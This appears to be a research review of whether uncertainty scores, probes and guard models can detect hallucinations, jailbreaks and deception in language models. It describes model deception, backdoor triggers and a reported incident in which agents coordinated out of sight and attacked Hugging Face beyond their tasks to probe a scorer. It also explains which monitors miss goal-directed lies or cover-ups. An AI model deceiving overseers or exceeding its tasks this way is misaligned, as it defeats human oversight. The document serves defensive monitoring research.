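The model saw three worked examples when the researchers tested its knowledge but only one with the new prompts, so part of the change may come from having fewer examples. Both studies also leave out questions that the model always gets wrong, which would include those where it learned a misconception. We therefore can't tell from these studies what share of all errors the model makes with high confidence.

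*HACK* also introduces the CM-Score, the share of these high-confidence errors that a method catches. Methods based on uncertainty do well on errors in general but much worse on this set, partly by definition, since the errors were selected for low uncertainty. Linear probes on the model's activations do only slightly worse on this set, which is more informative. When Simhi and colleagues raised the share of high-confidence errors in the probe's training data to 65%, the probe beat the existing methods by another 1–5%.

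### Misconceptions, and what a probe detects

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used it to compare uncertainty scores with probes trained on labelled right and wrong answers. The AUCs were:

| Score | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
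| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On three datasets of more ordinary questions, covering science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) reached 0.93–0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about as good as a detector that used the model's activations. Using the activations seems to help only on questions where the model favours the wrong answer.

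The comparison with semantic entropy is not quite fair, however. The probe classifies the model's activations after the model has processed an answer that somebody else wrote. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's own samples, so it has one value per question. A test on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question would give any such score an AUC of 0.5, however good it was. P(True) is a better comparison because it depends on the answer, and it also scores far below the probe.

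A high AUC for the probe could mean that the activations carry information about correctness, or that right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA differ in some other way. Cho and colleagues ruled out several simple cues. A probe that used only answer length reached an AUC of 0.54. When they reworded the answers and tested on questions the probe had not seen, the AUC was still about 0.93. The probe's direction also has a modest effect on what the model writes. Adding it to Qwen2-7B's activations while the model wrote its own answers lowered the error rate from 0.56 to 0.52, and reversing it raised the rate to 0.61. Random directions changed the rate by less than 0.01.

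These checks do not rule out that a probe could score well by recognising popular misconceptions. Most of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, and rewording them does not change that. Such a probe would be of little use for detecting an obscure wrong date.

The transfer tests support this worry, because they indicate that much of what a probe learns is specific to its training dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39–0.66 on the three ordinary datasets, which is close to chance for most models. On HaluEval, a set of deliberately hallucinated answers, their AUCs were 0.18–0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions of the TruthfulQA and HaluEval probes were almost at right angles.

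Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the average AUC much higher, to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models and to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B. Cues peculiar to one dataset seem unlikely to explain this, so these models probably do carry a signal closer to correctness. The GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. Cho and colleagues leave open whether these results extend to answers that a model writes freely, which a monitor would have to judge.

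So probes can catch some errors that uncertainty scores miss, but they need labelled examples of many kinds of error. Uncertainty scores were originally appealing largely because they would not need such examples.

### Which detector can register which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether repeated samples agree and whether the tokens have high probability. This gives four types, whose initials spell DECK, and the paper predicts which detectors will miss each type. The third detector in the table is a judge, a language model that checks the answer for factual errors.

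| Type of error | Samples | Token probability | Agreement score | Token-probability score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Disagree | High | Can detect | Misses | Can detect |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Misses | Misses | Only if trained independently |
| Confabulation | Disagree | Low | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Misses | Can detect | Can detect |

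Drift can occur even though two different answers can't both have a probability above 0.5. It can happen when a score averages over a sentence and the easy tokens hide a doubtful one, such as the year the bridge opened. The samples then disagree about the year, while the score for the whole sentence still indicates high confidence.

The table follows largely from the definitions of the scores, but experiments are needed to show how common each type is and whether particular kinds of question produce it. Chauhan ran Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four sets of short questions. One prediction was that questions about famous people and things would fall under "entrenched", and between 53% and 87% of them did. But these percentages include correct answers. If a model confidently names the author of a famous book, its answer falls into the same cell whether it is right or wrong. Only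 45 of the questions were about famous people and things, and the results differed clearly from those for ordinary questions only for Llama.

The predictions held up somewhat better for obscure subjects, where confabulation was the largest group for all three models, at 38–50%. Even there, GPT-4o and Gemini each had about 30% of their answers in the entrenched cell. Chauhan attributes this to the questions' use of templates. When asked for an unknown person's occupation, a model may repeatedly give the most common answer, such as "politician".

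The best detectors also performed worse on the stronger models. On TriviaQA, the best detector in each family had an AUC of 0.79–0.84 with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65–0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.63–0.67 with Gemini. Chauhan interprets this as a shift towards entrenched errors, which make up more of the remaining mistakes because a better model gets rid of its easy confusions first. That is plausible, but mistakes in the reference answers could also make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model is nearly always right. Both would lower the AUC, but only the first is a weakness of the detectors.

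All three families of detector failed on questions that have no known answer. The models still answered, and between 88% and 93% of the replies were confident inventions. GPT-4o's best AUCs were 0.50 for agreement, 0.48 for token probability and 0.53 for a judge. P(True) scored 0.33, so it tended to assign more confidence to the inventions than to the acceptable replies. A judge has no advantage here, because it doesn't have the answer either. A probe on Llama's final layer was also at chance, although one on an earlier layer reached 0.63. (Llama gave only 36 acceptable replies, so that figure is shaky.)

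Unanswerable questions are an extreme case, but a wider test also gives the first premise mixed support. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using three older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were answering short questions, writing long texts, staying faithful to a supplied document, and declining to discuss things that don't exist. They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and that the ranking of the scores changed substantially between settings.

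Confident errors can also arise in the document task, where any statement that the document doesn't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. A model that adds a well-known fact from memory to a summary has made an error by this standard, but it has no reason to be uncertain about the fact.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long text, a confabulation can lead to confident errors later. Suppose a model is writing a biography and guesses which university its subject attended. The token probabilities for the name are low, so a monitor could flag the guess. But the name is now part of the text that the model continues. The next sentence may describe the city around the campus, and the model can give those details high probabilities because they follow from the wrong university.

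Chakrabarti used Claude with web search to check the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest. The largest model made fewer new errors, with 29% of its supported claims followed by an unsupported one, compared with 74% for the smallest. But about half of the largest model's unsupported claims were followed by another.

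At the first fabrication, each model's token entropy and its disagreement with a stronger model both jump. The entropy then falls by half within one token, while the disagreement takes three to five tokens to fall by half.

Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for the unsupported claims, separating the first fabrication in a run from those that immediately followed it. The averages were:

| Model | First fabrication | Later fabrications | Difference |
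|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were 10,900 later fabrications and 2,858 first ones, so the score was lower on the larger group.

Chakrabarti calls self-monitoring "blind" to these errors, which is stronger than the table supports. The table compares two kinds of wrong claim and includes no correct claims. A score of 0.167 would still stand out if correct claims had an average semantic entropy of 0.05, but it would be useless if their average were 0.16. The experiment gives no AUC that would settle this, and semantic entropy is the only sampling-based detector in it. Still, the experiment supports treating an alarm at the first fabrication in a long text as a reason to doubt the text that follows, even where the later scores are low.

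### The reply that uncertainty scores were meant for confabulations

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue from failures like these that the mainstream uncertainty methods for language models "are just unsupervised clustering algorithms". They say these methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not whether they are correct. The claim doesn't cover token entropy, perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on labelled right and wrong answers.

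The description is accurate for semantic entropy, which sorts answers into clusters. EigV is close to a standard clustering technique. The case for P(True) is much weaker. Chen and colleagues show that activations for high and low values of P(True) form separate groups on one dataset, but one could say the same of almost any working classifier.

Their own data also suggest that the methods are not interchangeable. For each pair of methods, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. It was only 0.13 for semantic entropy and EigV, although both measure agreement. The methods may still miss the same errors, even though they flag mostly different questions.

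A defender of semantic entropy can answer that Farquhar and colleagues offered it only as a detector of confabulations. According to Chauhan, they explicitly set aside misconceptions, reasoning failures and lies. On this view, a score that indicates high confidence in a misconception is accurate, because the model is confident, and the fault lies in the training.

That is a fair defence of the method, but not of the first premise, which is about errors in general. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers in the field themselves evaluate these scores against the correctness of answers. The resulting AUC mixes errors that the score can detect with errors that it can't. Suppose a quarter of a model's errors are entrenched and the score ranks them no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, while it ranks the other three quarters with an AUC of 0.9. The overall AUC is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 ×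 0.9 = 0.80, which doesn't show that the score fails to detect a quarter of the errors. This is almost exactly the average AUC that made semantic entropy well known.

The other half of the defence is that one can combine uncertainty with other signals. This could help somewhat. On TriviaQA with Gemini, a judge and a token-probability score disagreed on 57% of the wrong answers, so each would have caught errors that the other missed. But the judge's AUC there was only 0.63, so its extra catches would come with many false alarms. On the unanswerable questions, none of the detectors had a signal that a combination could recover, and Chauhan found no weighting of them that moved the AUC outside the range 0.41–0.61.

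Evidence from outside the model is a better candidate for the second detector. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting answers into single claims and checking them against search engines, databases or, for logic, a proof checker. This could catch a misconception however confident the model is. The checks take time and money, but running them only on answers with high uncertainty would miss confident errors such as "Sydney" at 0.95. To catch these errors, a system has to check some answers with low uncertainty too, either by running the second detector on every answer or by drawing a random sample.

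## Uncertainty as a signal of harmful or deceptive behaviour

The second premise, that dangerous behaviour also raises a model's uncertainty, is hard to test because "uncertainty" can mean at least three things. It can be uncertainty about what is true, such as the year the bridge opened, or about what to do, such as whether to refuse a request. It can also mean that the input is unlike the training data, which gives little reason to trust the model's behaviour even if its answer is confident.

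| Case | Unsure what is true? | Unsure what to do? | Unfamiliar input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about an obscure bridge | Yes | No | No |
| A borderline request about a toxic chemical | No | Yes | No |
| Small talk in a language that is rare in the training data | No | No | Yes |
| An agent copies private files, as it planned to, and hides this | No | No | No |

An operator can't answer all three questions with a single score. They can't tell from a high score which kind of uncertainty caused it, and a low score on one question gives them little information about the other two. Only the second and fourth cases involve danger, and in the fourth there may be no uncertainty to detect.

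### Hesitation between refusing and complying

Some early evidence for the second premise comes from *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model becomes safer if it withholds its most uncertain replies. The study compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The base model had only learned to continue text. Vicuna had further training on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations. The third version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to steer the model, including towards refusing dangerous requests. The prompts came from AttaQ and AutoDAN, two collections designed to draw out harmful replies.

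| Model | Prompts | Safe replies | AUC, sequence probability | AUC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttaQ | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Base | AutoDAN | 9.0% | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna | AttaQ | 54.1% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | 11.5% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| RLHF | AttaQ | 92.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| RLHF | AutoDAN | 92.5% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the RLHF model, abstaining based on sequence probability filtered out 99% of the unsafe replies to AutoDAN but also withheld 10% of the safe ones. On AttaQ, it filtered out 70% of the unsafe replies and withheld 30% of the safe ones. The paper's claim that abstention filters out 70% to 99% of unsafe responses is based on these two operating points.

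The score performed at chance or worse on the base model, which gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of the prompts. This suggests that the score does not track harm itself. The more natural reading is that RLHF made refusal the confident default, and that the score rises when a prompt pushes the tuned model away from this default without fully overcoming it. The base model had never learned to refuse, so there was little to make it uncertain when it gave a harmful reply.

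On this reading, the score is highest for attacks that succeed about half the time. If a model refuses seven times out of ten and complies the other three, the entropy over those two choices is 0.61. If an attack works every time, the entropy is 0, just as it is for a request that the model always refuses. A fully reliable attack would therefore get the lowest score, even though it would cause the most harm. The compliant replies may differ in their details, which would raise semantic entropy, but so do the replies to any open-ended request.

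*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found this kind of wavering when it tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A model can refuse a request with one seed and comply with another. Confident refusals are also consistent with *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), in which models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish these refusals from confident correct answers.

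Reply length may also explain part of the result. Tomani and colleagues did not normalise the sequence score for length, so a long harmful reply gets a higher uncertainty score than a short refusal even if the model was equally confident at every step. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Vicuna also refused about half of the AttaQ prompts and its AUC on them was only 0.44.

The result is harder to interpret because, for the main results, the researchers counted a reply as safe if a keyword search identified it as a refusal. A monitor that ran the same search on each reply would have an AUC of 1.0 by construction, so the experiment doesn't show that uncertainty provides any information beyond whether the model refused. The figure of 10% or 30% of safe replies withheld is also hard to apply to a real service. Those replies were all to hostile prompts and most were refusals, which an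 operator loses almost nothing by withholding. The experiment included no ordinary questions from ordinary users, whose answers an operator would want to keep.

Tomani and colleagues also counted hedge words such as "perhaps". With RLHF models, this count was the best score for recognising unanswerable questions, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.48–0.60 for the scores based on probabilities. But it was no better than chance at detecting unsafe replies, with an AUC of 0.51 on AttaQ and 0.41 on AutoDAN.

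### Unfamiliar input

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. It is only as good as its training examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a second detector could help by flagging anything unlike the training data.

Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Its main detectors of unfamiliar input use two measures that appeared earlier in this report as uncertainty scores.

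The perplexity measure in the earlier section was based on the probability a model assigned to its own answer. MOOD instead trains a separate model to predict the text of safe conversations, then gives a new conversation a high score if that model predicts its text badly, including the user's messages. The score can be high even if the monitored model assigned a high probability to every word it wrote.

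Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations are from the average for safe conversations, relative to how much those activations normally vary. Suppose a model has two activations that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation 5 above average on the first is five standard deviations away, which is very unusual, while one 5 above average on the second is only half a standard deviation away. Real models have thousands of activations, and the covariance matrix in the formula also accounts for those that tend to rise and fall together.

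*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) already used such distances to reject strange or harmful requests that lay far from ordinary requests for help. A later version, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), computes one centre for safe inputs and another for unsafe ones, and flags inputs that are far from both. It does not flag inputs close to the unsafe centre because they are dangerous in familiar ways, which the guard model should already detect.

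Feng and colleagues add the unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score, with a weight chosen so that the combination still catches as many familiar failures as before. The threshold lets through 99% of ordinary safe conversations. For guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, the shares of failures caught were:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
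| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming in the written reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery of the user | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract says this combination raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. Adding only Mahalanobis distance to the guard model gave an average of 44.8%. These averages include the familiar failures in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the guard model caught 31% and the full combination caught 39%.

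Detectors of unfamiliar input improve a guard model with little extra computation. With the Qwen2.5 models, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters with these detectors did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without them. Collecting more training examples is not an obvious substitute for the detectors. When the researchers trained a guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, the greater variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but helped much less with most of the others.

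The gain is uneven, though, and it is smallest where an agent would do the most damage. Detection stayed near zero for both kinds of deception about tools and for insecure code. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's failure to averaging, the same weakness that hid the doubtful year in the sentence about the bridge. Averaging makes a short lie in an otherwise routine exchange hard to detect, however serious the lie is. For example, suppose a conversation has 200 tokens and a normal token has a perplexity of 5. If ten tokens contain a lie about a failed tool call and have a perplexity of 25 each, the average rises only to 6. If half of the conversation is gushing praise with a perplexity of 15 per token, the average rises to 10.

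They also tested two scores closer to uncertainty in the everyday sense. In one, five guard models read the same conversation and the highest of their scores counted, so that disagreement would raise the alarm. This caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than a single guard model, because the five made similar judgements. In the other, a language model stated how certain it was that the conversation was acceptable, which caught 10.3% on its own. Both scores measure the monitor's uncertainty about its verdict, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the reply.

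Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Combining it with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and combining it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's data reduced the 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. A few examples can therefore fix the problem once somebody knows which harmless group is missing, but the operator then has to list the harmless groups in advance instead of the failures.

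### False claims and low belief

Deception looks like a better candidate for the second premise. A liar asserts something while holding it to be false, and the conflict might show up as raised uncertainty. (There is a similar idea in human lie detection, that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth.)

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether uncertainty signals deception by comparing the entropy of honest and deceptive responses within models of several sizes. Neither kind of response consistently had higher entropy. On one dataset, deceptive responses had higher entropy in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but lower entropy in models with 12 and 27 billion. Probes could tell the two kinds of response apart, but removing everything in the activations that correlated with entropy barely changed their AUC. The paper concludes that the hypothesis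 is "decisively rejected", and suggests that the probes may rely on stylistic differences, such as response length.

A more promising approach is to ask the model about its claim. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) had models rate each answer in two ways. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both ratings use a ten-step scale that converts to a number between 0 and 1.

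The researchers studied two kinds of deception. In induced deception, the prompt tells the model to give a false answer. Emergent deception occurs without such an instruction, in scenarios where some pressure or conflict of interest favours misleading answers. Another language model read each question along with the reasoning and answer, and flagged deceptive responses. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

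When prompts asked for falsehoods, the average belief was only 0.05–0.12, while commitment was 0.21–0.52. When the prompt also asked for the highest confidence the model could justify, Qwen3-32B's commitment on one set of scenarios rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05. Commitment seems to matter to readers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

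Low belief was therefore a useful warning sign, with AUCs of up to 0.99 for induced deception and 0.89 for emergent deception. These AUCs measure how well belief ranks deceptive answers against the rest, not the percentage of lies the method catches.

The AUC of 0.99 also pools answers to different prompts, some of which included instructions to lie, so it could partly reflect differences between the prompts. The emergent cases are a fairer test because the deceptive and honest answers were given under the same instructions. Belief had AUCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on the two benchmarks with Qwen3-32B, and 0.716 and 0.825 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probabilities had lower AUCs with both models.

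This is good evidence that belief reports are useful for monitoring, but it doesn't support the premise that deception raises uncertainty. A model that gives its claim a 5% chance of being true has little uncertainty, because it gives a 95% chance to the claim being false. The entropy is 0.20 nats, the same as for a claim with a 95% chance of being true, compared with 0.69 nats at 50%, where uncertainty is highest. The method works because the model answers honestly when asked directly whether its claim is true.

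#### If the model misreports its belief

A model that lies in its answer could also lie about its belief in that answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) classifies feigned confidence and concealed doubt as forms of deception in their own right. If a model reports a belief of 0.95 for everything it writes, all its answers get the same score and the AUC is 0.5. If it reports higher belief in its lies than in its honest answers, the AUC falls below 0.5 and the monitor flags honest answers more often than lies.

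One precaution is to ask the model about its answer in a fresh conversation, where it may no longer have a reason to lie. Asad and colleagues showed models the original question and answer without the instructions that had produced them. For emergent deception, the average reported belief was 0.16–0.56 in deceptive answers and 0.77–0.81 in the others, so the low reports are not just an effect of playing a role. This precaution would not help against a model that maintains the same falsehood in every conversation.

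An uncertainty monitor would also fail if training had changed what the model reports as true. Asad and colleagues tested models with a backdoor, which other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, average belief in the false answers was 0.84 for a version of Gemma and 0.87 for a version of Qwen. For the Qwen version, the AUCs of belief, commitment and token probability were all between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believed the false answers. A model that had learned to misreport its belief would produce the same numbers, and the monitor would fail in either case.

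How well a detector works on lies a model was prompted to tell may be a poor guide to how well it works on lies a model was trained to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to keep a secret. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and chooses French word endings accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. The model's written reasoning shows that it is aware of the secret while denying it. One of the detectors asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect statement and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. Its AUC was 0.93 on prompted lies but only 0.62 on the trained ones.

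Training is not the only reason for that drop, because the same detector also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret. It seems to be bad at detecting this sort of lie in general. A probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?" gives a cleaner comparison. The probe did well when the model was prompted to keep the secret and much worse when the model was trained to keep it.

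A judge that read the written reasoning performed best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) of 0.82. But this judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

Internal signals other than uncertainty scores may eventually do better. In *Rift* (2026), a model plays a bluffing game and invents its own lies. A measure of its activations called residual rank separates these lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 1.0, even when the model is instructed to sound natural and avoid suspicion. However, the lies came from a prompt, and the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested also looked good in that setting.

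### Misbehaviour on purpose

Another argument against the second premise doesn't depend on any one detector. Uncertainty scores rise when a model spreads its probability over several answers or actions. When a model pursues a goal competently, one action will often serve that goal best, and the model will put most of its probability on that action whether the goal is good or bad. So a capable model pursuing a bad goal need not be uncertain, and if greater capability makes the best action easier to find, its uncertainty should fall as it improves.

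Shi and colleagues give an example in which three models make the same false claim, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The first lacks the facts and produces something plausible. The second has seen the mixed evidence but agrees with the user because training rewarded agreement. The third makes the claim because it serves an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. Only the first lacks knowledge in a way that an uncertainty score could detect. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend calibration as a remedy for deception that arises as a side effect of training, but not for deception that serves a goal. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction for their own method, listing "deliberate" deception among the things semantic entropy won't detect.

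In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking benchmark used an unsanctioned message board to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. The case is an example of purposeful action, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the agents' uncertainty, so we don't know what an uncertainty monitor would have registered.

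The argument shows only that uncertainty need not rise, and there are some reasons to think it sometimes would. Developers train models against harmful behaviour, and a harmful plan could set that training against the goal. The RLHF version of Llama 2 seems to have hesitated for roughly this reason. But the hesitation lasts only as long as the conflict, which further training can weaken. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. Before and after, they showed it pairs of its own replies, one deceptive and one honest. The share of cases in which the model predicted it would give the deceptive reply rose from 9% to 48% on one benchmark and from 31% to 74% on another. After fine-tuning, it still recognised 95–99% of deceptive replies as deceptive, so the training had reduced its reluctance to deceive without removing its ability to recognise deception.

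An agent might also be unsure whether a harmful task will succeed because the task is difficult. An agent that breaks into a server may have to guess which of several weaknesses will let it in, and its entropy would be high while it guesses. But an agent with permission to test the same server would have to make the same guesses. The entropy would reflect the difficulty of the task, so the operator could not use it to tell whether the agent had permission.

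Ranking actions by uncertainty can place a cover-up below a possible mistake, as the two agents from the first section show. One was told to delete an old folder and can't tell which of two folders the user meant, so it picks one in six samples out of ten and the other in four, which gives an entropy of 0.67. In all ten samples, the other agent deletes an audit log that would have exposed it, so its entropy is 0. A monitor that stops the more uncertain agent prevents the possible mistake but lets the cover-up through. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because most of an agent's routine actions would be just as certain as deleting the log.

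## What AUC measures and what goes into a reported value

The third premise, that AUC shows how well a score separates failures from the rest, is partly true by definition. A small example makes the definition concrete. Suppose a detector scores seven cases. The three failures get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four acceptable cases get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold one score at a time gives these operating points:

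| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where no case raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where every case does. It rises by a third for each failure flagged and moves right by a quarter for each acceptable case flagged.

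AUC is the area under this staircase. Each move to the right adds a strip a quarter wide, and the four strips have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1:

AUC = 1/4 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

Counting pairs gives the same number. The 3 failures and 4 acceptable cases form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The failure at 0.9 outscores all four acceptable cases, the one at 0.6 outscores three and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The two calculations agree because the height of each strip is the share of failures that outscore one particular acceptable case.

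If a failure and an acceptable case have the same score, the threshold passes both at once, so the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts half as much as a correctly ranked one. Ties are common with agreement scores. For example, semantic entropy is 0 whenever all ten samples agree, so all such answers tie, whether they are right or wrong.

### Two changes that leave AUC the same

AUC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Each pair counts only by which of its two scores is higher, and a rescaling that keeps the order keeps the result of every comparison. Squaring the seven scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09, but the same 9 pairs are still in the right order. For the same reason, perplexity and 1 minus the length-normalised likelihood always have the same AUC, since one rises whenever the other does. (It also follows that AUC can't show whether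 a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk.)

The rescaling has to apply the same rule to every score. Length normalisation doesn't qualify, because it changes a long answer's score by more than a short one's and can reverse their order.

AUC also stays the same when only the base rate changes. Suppose each of the four acceptable cases turns up 100 times instead of once. The base rate drops from 43% to 0.7%, but with 400 acceptable cases, 900 of the 1,200 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is still 0.75. The true positive rate depends only on the failures and the false positive rate only on the acceptable cases, so the curve doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Precision does fall. At a threshold of 0.6, two of the three alarms were real before the change, and only two of 102 are real afterwards.

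This second invariance holds only if the extra cases have scores like those of the old ones. If we instead add four very easy acceptable cases, all with a score of 0.05, we get 12 new pairs, all in the right order. The AUC rises to 21/24, or 0.875, though the detector is no better at the cases it already had. The same detector can therefore have a higher AUC on a benchmark padded with easy questions than on one made up of difficult questions.

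### Why researchers use it

A developer who publishes a new uncertainty score doesn't know who will use it. A hospital and a games company would set different thresholds, and any threshold the developer picked to compare methods would favour some over others. AUC doesn't require a threshold. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) criticises AUC but grants that it is a single, objective number that all researchers will get from the same data.

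The scores also have different scales. The semantic entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 to 2.30, P(True) ranges from 0 to 1, and Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. AUC depends only on the order of each method's scores, so researchers can compare the methods without converting their scores to a common scale.

AUC's insensitivity to the base rate is useful when test sets differ in difficulty. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu et al., 2025) tested a dozen methods on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the model was right about 95% of the time. Most of the methods looked alike there when measured by how accuracy improves as the model withholds its most doubtful answers, because little accuracy was left to gain. But by AUC, perplexity was close to chance and the other methods were clearly better.

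AUC is also easy to estimate, because it only requires counting pairs in a set of labelled cases, without modelling how the scores are distributed. But a reliable estimate needs enough failures, however many acceptable cases there are. In the example with seven cases, leaving out the failure at 0.3 would raise the AUC from 0.75 to 0.875.

If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better choice at any threshold and has the higher AUC. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, even when the AUCs are equal. A second detector might rank the same seven cases with one acceptable case first, then all three failures, then the other three acceptable cases. Each failure outscores three acceptable cases, so this detector's AUC is also 9/12. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm does better with the second detector,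 which catches all three failures where the first catches two. If no false alarms are tolerable, the first is better because it catches one failure and the second catches none.

ROC curves often cross because researchers mostly compare detectors of similar quality. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which one classifier beat the others at every threshold on only one dataset.

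### Hand's objection

Hand thinks AUC has a deeper fault than crossing curves. His argument concerns AUC as a summary of how much damage a detector's mistakes do. A miss has one cost and a false alarm another, and the average cost per case at a given threshold is

loss = cost of a miss × base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The argument then goes as follows.

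1. If we know the ratio of the two costs, we can choose the threshold with the smallest loss.
2. If we don't know the ratio, we can give each possible ratio a weight that reflects how plausible it is, and average the smallest losses.
3. Each ratio has its own best threshold, so weighting ratios amounts to weighting thresholds.
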